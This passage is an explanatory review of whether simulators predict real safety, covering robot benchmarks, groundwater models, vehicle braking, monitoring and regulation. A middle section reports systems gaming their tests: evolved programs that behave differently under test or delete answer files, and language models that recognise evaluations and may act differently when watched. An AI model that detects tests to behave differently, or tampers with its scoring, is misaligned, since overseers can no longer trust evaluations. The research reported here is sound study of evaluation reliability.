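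A correlation doesn't measure how large the ranking mistakes are, so both teams also report a second number. For each policy, they find the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences across all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of attempts, and the simulator swaps the first two. The differences are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, which average 6.7. Ranawaka and colleagues report 1.8 points for SimFoundry, so the policies it ranked in the wrong order were almost equally good.

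*RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a large simulated benchmark, but its direct comparison with real robots tested only three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two of the policies succeeded both in simulation and on real robots, and the third failed in both.

The same simulator can be accurate on one task and badly wrong on another. *AutoEval* (2025) compares SIMPLER, a simulator from 2024, with real robots, using 50 attempts per policy and task. The simulated results matched the real ones well for opening a drawer. But one policy did very poorly at putting an aubergine in a sink in SIMPLER, though it usually succeeded on the real robot.

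### Learned simulators

In all these simulators, a physics program calculates how objects move. A learned simulator is instead a neural network, trained on recordings, that predicts the next camera image from the current one and the robot's next action. Its developers don't have to specify values such as the friction of a table, but they also can't look those values up in the program.

Jain and colleagues tested one such simulator, Ctrl-World, and found that it often produced false images when the robot touched an object. It also misranked policies whose real scores differed by 22 percentage points on the average measure described above. They concluded that openly available learned simulators were not yet reliable enough to compare policies in varied scenes.

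Results from 2026 are better. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, with 20 starting positions for each. But the researchers drew these positions from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the comparison gives little information about unfamiliar scenes. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares simulated results for eight policies with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots, and finds closely matching rankings. The match improved with more simulated trials. The comparison took the equivalent of 100 hours on a single high-end chip. An AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each simulated attempt had succeeded, so the simulated ranking depends on that model's judgement as well as on the simulator.

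There is now fairly good evidence that simulators can rank robot policies when the simulator copies the real scenes closely and the policies differ substantially. The evidence is weaker for policies of similar quality and for materials that are hard to simulate. Jain and colleagues' scenes leave out soft objects and complicated contacts, which the real RoboArena tests include, and they don't regard PolaRiS as a full replacement for real tests.

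### Predicting failure rates

Fewer results address whether the simulated success rate itself is right. In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated success rates were close to real ones across three tasks and four policies. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, the simulated scores were slightly too high, so taking them literally would mean expecting too few failures.

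*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that, for one policy that packs soft toys, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training steps and fell sharply by 7,000. Such agreement can help a developer decide when to stop training. For some other policies, however, the simulator reproduced the trend but not the success rates. The researchers attribute this to remaining differences in appearance and physics, and to chance, since they had only 16 to 27 attempts for each version of a policy.

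Small numbers of real runs limit all these comparisons. Jain and colleagues ran each policy 20 times per real environment. If a policy succeeds 18 times out of 20, its true success rate could be anything from about 68% to 99%, so a simulator that predicts 75% agrees with the result as well as one that predicts 90%. None of the experiments had nearly enough real runs to check a failure rate of one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

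Single attempts are even harder to predict. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that simulated and real attempts from the same starting position may correlate only weakly. To get a steadier prediction, the researchers simulated 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one and averaged the results.

The pedestrian experiment shows how a simulator can be good at finding faults and still give a poor failure rate. It predicted failure in 2% of cases. Suppose we apply the track results to all 1,294 cases, so that 62.5% of the predicted failures are real and one in 15 of the predicted passes is really a failure. The overall failure rate is then

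0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067 ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%, which is four times the simulated rate. More than 80% of the real failures would be in cases that passed in the simulator, simply because there are so many of them. The 8% is not a serious estimate. The team deliberately chose some passing cases that lay close to failures, and the confidence intervals allow anything from under 1% to about 33%. But it does mean that the rate depends mostly on how often the simulator misses a failure, and a search for failures measures that badly.

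The claim that simulators predict failure rates therefore has the weakest support. Some simulators come close to the real failure rate on tasks that robots often fail, but these experiments provide no direct evidence about the rare failures that matter most for safety.

### Groundwater predictions checked years later

Robotics researchers can compare a simulation with reality within days. Hydrologists have had to wait much longer, but they have a longer record of such comparisons. They use post-audits, which compare an old prediction with what happened during the period it covered.

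In *Predictive Accuracy of a Ground-Water Model* (1986), Leonard Konikow of the US Geological Survey audited a model of two river basins in central Arizona. The modeller had calibrated it with about 40 years of data, up to 1964, and used it to predict how water levels would change over the next ten years. At 77 wells, the predicted fall exceeded the actual fall by an average of 73 feet (22 m), mainly because farmers and towns pumped much less water than the modeller had assumed. But the errors in pumping and in water level were not largest in the same places, so Konikow also suspected the model, which treated the flow as two-dimensional and ignored the sinking of the land.

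Konikow and his colleague John Bredehoeft collected further cases in *Ground-Water Models Cannot Be Validated* (1992), a paper whose title anticipates the argument that Oreskes and colleagues made two years later. One case was a nuclear waste site in thick salt beds in New Mexico. People had thought the salt was dry, but brine seeped into the rooms that miners cut into it. This kind of error is worse than a wrong parameter, because calibration cannot make a model predict how much brine arrives if the model has no term for brine flowing through salt.

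Bredehoeft later tried to estimate how often this happens. In *The Conceptualization Model Problem* (2005), he defined a surprise as new data that invalidates the accepted picture of a site, so modellers must replace the model's structure rather than adjust its numbers. From the limited data available, he estimated that surprises occur in 20% to 30% of model studies. He concluded that the models carry an uncertainty many users overlook, not that they are useless.

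Modelers usually express uncertainty by running a model many times with different parameter values, but these runs all share one structure, so they miss errors in that structure. If a groundwater model has a 25% chance of a wrong structure, a thousand runs that all predict clean water at a well cannot by themselves justify more than about 75% confidence in that prediction. The chance of a wrong structure may be much lower for cars and robots, because engineers can take a brake apart but nobody can see most of an aquifer. Engineers can also repeat a failed test the next morning, whereas the errors in the Arizona model took ten years to appear.

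## When the tested system exploits or recognises the simulator

Engineers often train a robot's controller in the simulator, which changes the controller until it scores well there, whereas an aquifer stays the same whatever a hydrologist's model predicts. If the simulator is wrong in a way that favours the controller, training tends to produce a controller that exploits the error. The simulator's error then depends on the controller being tested, so a limit δ measured on other controllers may not hold for this one. The limit can also fail if a system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the two.

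### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose engineers have 100 candidate controllers for the car and want the one with the shortest stopping distance from 14 m/s. In reality every candidate needs 21 m, so all of them would hit an obstacle 20 m away. The simulator's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. The engineers pick the candidate with the shortest simulated distance. The lowest of 100 such predictions is on average 2.5 m too low, so the chosen controller appears to stop after 18.5 m and looks better than the others only because of simulator error.

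A measured limit on the error doesn't prevent this. For 95% of the candidates, the prediction is within 1.96 m of the truth. But the chance that at least one of the 100 predictions is more than 1.96 m too low is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%, and the engineers always choose the candidate with the lowest prediction.

Selection can still be useful. If the real stopping distances also vary around 21 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, the best of 100 candidates appears to stop in about 17.5 m but actually stops in about 19.2 m. Half of its apparent lead over the average candidate is real, but its safety margin is 0.8 m instead of the apparent 2.5 m.

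Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. Let J(θ) be the average score of controller θ over all versions of a simulator, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n versions drawn at random. Then

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where E is the average over all possible draws and each maximum is over all controllers. In any draw, the best score is at least as high as the score of the truly best controller, so the same holds for the averages. Muratore and colleagues call the difference the simulation optimisation bias. It shrinks as n grows, but their proof treats reality as one more draw from the same set. An error common to every version of the simulator doesn't shrink.

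*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the problem as a game. One player builds a simulator, and the other looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. A limit on this gap that is safe for every trained controller would have to cover that worst policy. Engineers can't run every policy in the real world, but they can freeze the controller after training and measure the gap for that controller alone. If they retrain it, they have to measure again.

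### Behaviour that works only in the simulator

Researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the highest-scoring candidates, have known for decades that candidates can exploit flaws in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of their examples. In 1997, Feldt evolved a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded gentle stops, and the program almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. These controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft.

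In another case, a simulator of soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The evolved robots shrank to a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact, and the program then pushed them back up. This correction added energy from nowhere, which made the robots vibrate and drift along. Selection favoured the robots that gained most from this error, so it grew. Long time steps also caused an error in the toy brake simulator, but nothing there made it grow.

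In some of the stories, the fault is in the score rather than the simulated physics. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of walking and scored them on their average speed, but they evolved into tall towers that fell over. A real tower would fall over too, so better physics would not have fixed the problem.

These are anecdotes that the editors picked from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often such things happen. More recent work provides measurements. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller for a robotic fish in a simulator that calculates the water's force from the tail's speed at that instant. In this model, thrust is proportional to v², with

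v = A × 2πf,

where A is the size of the stroke and f its frequency. Halving A and doubling f leaves the thrust unchanged, so the simulator cannot distinguish a large, slow stroke from a small, fast flutter. A real fish gets its thrust from whirls of water that the simulator leaves out.

In simulation, a controller that could move a fish's tail in any way learned to flutter it. In the experiments used to fit the water model, 92% of the power in the tail's velocity was below 4 Hz. For this controller the share was 44%, so more than half the power was at frequencies the experiments had barely covered. Maloney and colleagues then capped the frequency, which raised the share to 97% in simulation. In an outdoor pool, the capped controller brought the real fish within 5 cm of its target in 16 of 30 attempts. The share below 4 Hz in the pool could be as low as 62%, partly because the team had mistakenly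 set the cap at 6 Hz instead of 4. They never ran the unrestricted controller on the real fish, so they don't know whether the flutter would have failed.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested walking controllers for a four-legged robot. Controllers trained in three rebuilt versions of a learned simulator scored between 3.79 and 5.13 in those versions, while one trained in the original developers' version scored 2.07. In a separate physics simulator, the three higher-scoring controllers fell in every episode, while the lower-scoring one fell in 10% of episodes. The scores are not strictly comparable because the rebuilt versions lacked a penalty for uncertain predictions. Singh had no real robot on which to test the controllers.

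The rebuilt simulators were trained on 10,000 recorded moments of walking that included no falls, and they almost never predicted one. More accurate predictions did not solve the problem. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of the original simulator on data from the physics simulator. All 18 then predicted the robot's state better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced controllers that failed. Singh does not know why, but one likely reason is that accuracy was measured on recordings of good walking, whereas a controller in training tries many other movements.

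### Randomising the simulator's parameters

A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the program draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass and delay during training, so that the controller has to work for all of them. A controller trained only at μ = 0.7 might learn to start braking 14.4 m before an obstacle, which is too late at μ = 0.6. If μ varies between 0.5 and 0.9, the controller has to learn to brake from 20 m away.

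Muratore and colleagues tested this on two machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Controllers trained with random parameters worked on the real machines in most cases. Controllers trained with one fixed set of values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in every trial with the pole and all but two with the ball. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) adds theoretical support, proving that, for a finite or sufficiently smooth family of simulators, the loss of a controller trained with random parameters, compared with the best possible controller, grows more slowly than the length of the task. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, makes the broader claim that randomisation can reduce all kinds of gap between simulation and reality.

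Randomising a simulator's parameters works only if they can produce the actual discrepancy between simulation and reality, as *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) states. Sometimes a parameter covers an effect nobody modelled. On a road that drops 5 m in every 100, a car with a friction coefficient μ of 0.7 slows almost exactly as it would on a level road with μ = 0.65, so varying the friction also covers the slope. But if the program draws one value of μ for the whole road, it can never produce a dry road with ice under a bridge. The paper's examples of discrepancies that randomised parameters miss include humanoid robot motors whose resistance depends on their position.

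Some methods adjust the ranges automatically during training, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that they adjust only the parameters someone selected. *World Models* (2026), another survey, adds that the physics engine stays fixed, including any wrong assumptions about how objects touch. With the fish, varying the strength of the water's force changes the thrust of the large stroke and the flutter equally, so the simulator still doesn't distinguish between them.

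In some of its simulated tasks, *SPiDR* (2025) tested controllers by changing a property, such as mass or motor strength, that had not varied during training. Controllers trained with ordinary randomisation broke the safety limits, while those trained with the paper's own, more cautious method stayed within them.

Engineers could vary everything they can think of over very wide ranges, but according to *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), overly wide ranges can include impossible tasks or make controllers too cautious. Muratore and colleagues admit that even with wide ranges, nobody can guarantee that the randomised simulators cover the real system. Their results were worse for the pole than for the ball, and they suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear that the simulator left out.

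### Systems that recognise a test

In one of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The rates in the main population rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. This did not involve any error in the simulated physics.

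Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. Organisms evolved that randomly performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test and then copied themselves faster. He solved the problem only by tracking copying rates in the main population.

These organisms did not understand what a test was. They needed only one reliable difference between test and use, and selection that rewarded a different response to each. Suppose a system breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will see a violation rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate in real use. If it recognises all of them, testers will see no violations however many tests they run, even if the simulated physics is perfect.

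### How often language models recognise tests

Safety researchers often test language models by giving them invented tasks or placing them in simulated workplaces. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish such tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation, and used the share of "test" answers as a score.

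The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best.

The numbers depend partly on how researchers collect the records. In a separate comparison of six models, the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies as the most like real use. Li and colleagues also replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations with new ones written by the judging model, but the differences between model families remained.

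A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. Li and colleagues cite two results on unprompted recognition. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on some tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates may underestimate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

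*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

None of these figures shows that a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognition and changed behaviour as separate questions. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of the two was measured.

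The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers strengthen or suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several in which this changed models' safety-related behaviour, including one in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. So recognising a test can probably affect how a model behaves. But the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary tests, and changing a model's internal activity may have other effects.

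The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a safety margin, as they could for a known error in a simulated stopping distance.

### When a test is not sealed off

Anyone who tests dangerous behaviour in a simulator assumes that events in the test have no effects outside it and that the tested system can't interfere with the program that scores it.

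Both assumptions can be false. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program for repairing software. It compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real organisations.

W, the list of assumptions about the environment, should therefore include the test's isolation as well as the road's friction. Engineers have to check that isolation from outside the simulator, for instance by inspecting its network connections, because a simulated trace records only the events that the simulator represents.

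## Adding field data and monitoring to simulation evidence

Engineers can check some of a simulation's assumptions, such as whether there is ice under a particular bridge on a given night, only after the system enters service. They therefore limit where the system may operate, have it check some assumptions while it runs, and compare its record on real roads with the simulator's predictions. Simulation is then one of several pieces of evidence, and someone has to decide how much it should count.

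### Limiting where the system operates

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), these conditions can include the weather, area, time of day and road features. For the braking car, the domain might be level roads with a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.5, at speeds up to 14 m/s.

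A domain turns some of the assumptions in W into conditions of use. Not every road has a μ of at least 0.5, but people can try to keep the car on roads that do. Some limits are easy to enforce, since a map can keep the car off steep streets and software can cap its speed. But friction can change within an hour, so the car has to check it while driving.

A narrow domain also leaves fewer conditions for the simulator to represent. The EU has so far allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), automated valet parking will be the first use without this limit. Cars using it drive themselves only in parking areas, at no more than 30 km/h.

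### Monitoring an assumption step by step

Runtime monitoring means checking during operation whether an assumption still holds. For the braking car, it could work like this:

1. Engineers state the assumption: μ is at least 0.5, which lets the car stop within 20 m from 14 m/s if it brakes at once.
2. They choose an observable sign that it may be false. When a car brakes, its wheels turn slightly slower than its speed would suggest, and on a slippery road the difference is larger for the same braking force. Air temperature and camera images of the road provide further signs.
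3. The car estimates μ from these signs and compares the estimate with a threshold. If estimates can be wrong by 0.1, the threshold has to be 0.6, because a road that seems to have a μ of 0.59 may really have 0.49.
4. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the car moves to a safer state. At 6.3 m/s it can stop within 20 m even if μ is only 0.1, so it slows to that speed, or stops in a safe place if it can't continue.

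The second step is difficult. Braking at 2 m/s² shows directly only that μ is at least 0.2, because the car uses no more grip than that. Checking directly that μ is at least 0.5 would require braking at 4.9 m/s², which passengers would not tolerate every few hundred metres. The car therefore has to infer the available grip from indirect signs, and engineers have to measure how accurate those inferences are on real roads.

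The EU rules call a response of this kind a "control strategy". One example is lowering the maximum speed on a poor surface. The last resort is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a vehicle must both detect a change and determine what it implies for safety. A learned model may predict that collisions are more common in fog without showing how much the car should slow down. The stopping formula gives this amount. If fog reduces the view from 20 m to 10 m and μ is 0.5, the highest safe speed falls from 14 m/s to 9.9 m/s.

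### What a monitor can miss

A monitor checks only the quantities its engineers chose, but it may still respond to causes they didn't list. Oil, wet leaves and ice all reduce friction, so a friction monitor can respond to oil even if the engineers never thought of it. It can't detect that the radar has missed an obstacle. Engineers could instead monitor how strongly the car slows when it brakes, which would also reveal worn brakes and steep hills. But this measurement is available only once the car is braking, perhaps with an obstacle already ahead. In general, measuring something closer to the failure covers more causes but leaves less time to respond.

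The warning may come too late even when the monitor works. If the car drives onto ice at 14 m/s and detects the ice at once, it needs almost 8 s and about 80 m to slow to 6.3 m/s, because the ice limits braking. For most of that distance, it could not stop for an obstacle 20 m ahead. If a camera recognises the ice 16 m before the car reaches it, and μ is 0.5 on the road up to the ice, the car can brake hard and reach the edge at 6.3 m/s.

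The system also needs a safer state to move to. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast lane may be in more danger than before, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Regulators are still working on this. A British paper from September 2026 lists open questions about how to define such a state and what must happen after a vehicle reaches it, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules.

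A monitor that sometimes fails can still reduce the risk greatly. If one emergency stop in 1,000 happens on ice, and the monitor slows the car in time in 95% of those cases, only one stop in 20,000 happens on ice at a dangerous speed. But the 95% has to come from tests on real ice, because a simulator with a poor model of ice could give a misleading figure for the monitor as well as the brakes.

### Failures per scenario

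Some risk remains after any amount of testing. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) examine how to estimate this remaining risk for automated vehicles. They compare mile-based testing, in which a car meets situations as they arise, with scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose situations likely to cause trouble.

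Their measure is the probability of failure per scenario, θ. It is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If engineers divide driving into n types of scenario, then

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ,

where pᵢ is the share of driving that type i makes up and θᵢ is the failure rate within that type. Suppose 70% of scenarios involve following another car, 25% involve a car cutting in and 5% involve a pedestrian stepping out. If the failure rates are 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, θ is 0.082%. A tester who ran equal numbers of each type would see failures in 0.37% of runs, more than four times as many. Engineers therefore have to reweight the results by the shares pᵢ, as in importance sampling, and those shares change when a city builds new roads or digs up old ones.

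Engineers often stop testing once they have covered a chosen proportion of the possible scenarios. Zhao and colleagues object that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. They would base the decision to stop on how much risk assessors will accept. The 3/N rule then gives the number of failure-free scenarios needed, provided testers sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

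Whether chosen scenarios are better for finding faults depends on the fault. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may barely improve a system's safety.

To compare the two methods, they adapt a model from software testing in which testers repair every fault they find without adding new ones. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, and a car has a fault that causes a failure in one in ten scenarios of a single type. The testers can run 1,000 scenarios, either ten of each type or all drawn at random from normal driving.

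| Share of driving made up by the faulty type | Chance that ten tests of each type miss the fault | Chance that 1,000 random tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 20% | 35% | about 2 in a billion |

Chosen scenarios do better than random ones when the dangerous type is rare, and worse when it is common. A fault that chosen tests miss when the type is common has greater consequences, because it affects one scenario in 50, compared with only one in 10,000 for a fault that random tests miss when the type is rare.

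### When simulated and real failure rates agree

Zhao and colleagues also propose a test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. They call it risk estimation fidelity. If θ̂ˢ is the rate estimated from simulated runs and θ̂ʳ the rate estimated from real ones, the simulator passes when

Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α.

Here ε is the largest difference the assessors will accept, and 1 − α is the confidence they require.

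In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). The assessors want 95% confidence that the true rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. With 4,000 simulated runs, it rises to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, and 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses (2.9%). The confidence is now just above 95%, so the simulator passes.

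The two estimates can differ because of chance in the simulated sample, chance in the real sample, and the simulator's own bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first. After passing the test, the engineers in the example run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the rate in the simulator. But the 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 2% to 5.4%.

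The test has several weaknesses, some of which Zhao and colleagues point out. The two estimates can be equal even when the simulator and the road produce different failures. The test also treats errors in both directions alike, although a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm. It is least useful for rare failures. If neither the 500 real runs nor the 2,000 simulated ones contained a failure, both estimates would be zero, and the simulator would pass with complete confidence under the example's formula, even though the real failure rate could be as high as 0.6%.

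The engineers in the example also compare the improved simulator with the same 500 road scenarios as before. This comparison is partly calibration, so the final 95% match is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Combining simulated and road data

Zhao and colleagues leave the problem of combining the two kinds of data to future work, but their numbers can illustrate a simple method. Engineers treat the simulation as prior evidence and update it with road data. They first decide how much a simulated run is worth. If it is worth w road runs, the combined estimate of the near-miss rate is

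(17 + 45w) / (500 + 2,000w).

The table shows the result for three values of w, with 95% intervals from the corresponding beta distributions.

| Value of a simulated run, in road runs | Estimated near-miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.9% to 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 1.9% to 4.5% |
| 0 | 3.4% | 2.0% to 5.2% |

Discounting the simulator hardly changes the lower end of the interval but raises the upper end a lot. If a regulator required a rate below 4%, the car would pass if simulated runs counted at full weight but fail if they counted at a tenth of that weight. The road data give some reason to discount the simulator. If the real rate were 2.25%, as in the simulator, there would be only about a 6% chance of 17 or more near misses in 500 scenarios.

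The choice of w matters even more when there are no failures. Suppose the car completes 10,000 simulated emergency stops and 500 real ones without a collision, and the engineers want to show that fewer than one in 1,000 stops (0.1%) fails. If each simulated stop counts as much as a real one, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,500, or about 0.03%. Without the simulation it is 0.6%, six times the limit. The results support the claim only if w is at least 0.25. The engineers can't tell from collision-free runs whether w should be that high, so they need other evidence, such as measured differences between simulated and real stops.

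A discount also can't correct for conditions the simulator leaves out. If the 10,000 simulated stops include no ice, counting them as 2,500 real stops still treats them as evidence about all roads. It is better to use them only for the conditions they represent and to add the risk from other conditions separately. If one stop in 1,000 happens on ice, and nobody knows how often the car fails there, the engineers have to allow for ice adding up to 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

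As road data accumulate, the simulated runs affect the estimate less. After 20,000 road scenarios with 680 near misses, the estimated near-miss rate is between 3.3% and 3.4% whether the 2,000 simulated runs count fully or not at all. A software update partly reverses this, because the older road data then come from a different version of the car. Engineers have to discount those data too, or show that the update didn't affect the relevant behaviour.

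### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It shows which claim each piece of evidence supports. A small part of one for the braking car might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops within 20 m wherever μ is at least 0.5 | A proof and track tests | Searching for violations |
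| The simulated stopping distance is wrong by at most 1 m | Measured stops | None, since this claim is about the simulator |
| The monitor detects ice in time | Tests on real ice | Varying the position of the ice |
| Fewer than one emergency stop in 1,000 fails | Simulated and real stops | Supplying most of the stops |

To see how much depends on simulation, a reader can remove the simulation evidence and check which claims still have enough support. The first three claims lose little, but the last no longer has enough support because 500 real stops are too few.

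UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Another standard, ISO 21448, concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle. Developers who follow it are expected to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Nobody can list the unknown ones, but field data can put an upper bound on how often they occur. If 3,000 hours of representative driving reveal no new kind of hazard, the 3/N rule suggests that new kinds appear less than once in 1,000 hours, though some of those could still be deadly.

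### What regulators ask of a simulator

The EU rules set detailed requirements for simulators used to approve fully automated vehicles. They define validation as checking how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses, which is close to Parker's adequacy for purpose. The manufacturer has to justify the modelling assumptions, estimate numerical errors and find out which parameters affect the results most. It also has to explain why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the test, estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin where necessary. The manufacturer documents all of this in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which may also run physical tests.

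These requirements address many of the known ways a simulator can mislead, but two of them are weaker than they look. To estimate the uncertainty from a model's structure, manufacturers may compare different models, but this can't reveal an omission that all the models share. The rules also require the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No sample of scenarios can establish that by itself. The manufacturer also needs a reason to expect the simulator's errors to stay similar in other scenarios, for instance that they come from how it models the brakes and not the street layout.

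The handbook goes to the authority, and the credibility requirements don't oblige anyone to publish it, so outsiders may not be able to tell how much of a vehicle's approval depends on simulation.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted similar rules for wider use, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. An amendment proposed in June, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

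Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Important details about simulators also remain open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones had still not settled how to define credibility levels or handle uncertainties and safety margins.

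London notes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global regulation sets no minimum accuracy for simulators, and suggests this is because accuracy depends so much on how people configure them. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and benefits from rules that encourage its use. Still, a single threshold would make little sense, because the acceptable error depends on the safety margin.

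In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly investigates after they are on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the draft global regulation. Consumer Reports (2026), a product-testing non-profit, replied that without independent assessment a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. In July 2026 NHTSA also began collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods.

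The EU rules require manufacturers to keep reporting after approval. Manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and, within a month, certain other problems that need a remedy, including operation outside the design domain and failures to reach a minimal risk condition. Each year they must show that the vehicle's safety record is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale. They must also report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios, which lets engineers add missing conditions to their simulators.

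The annual reports give figures per hour or per kilometre. Consumer Reports wants American manufacturers to report the distance driven too, because the number of crashes means little without it. Even with that figure, two companies' crash rates are comparable only if their cars drive in similar conditions.
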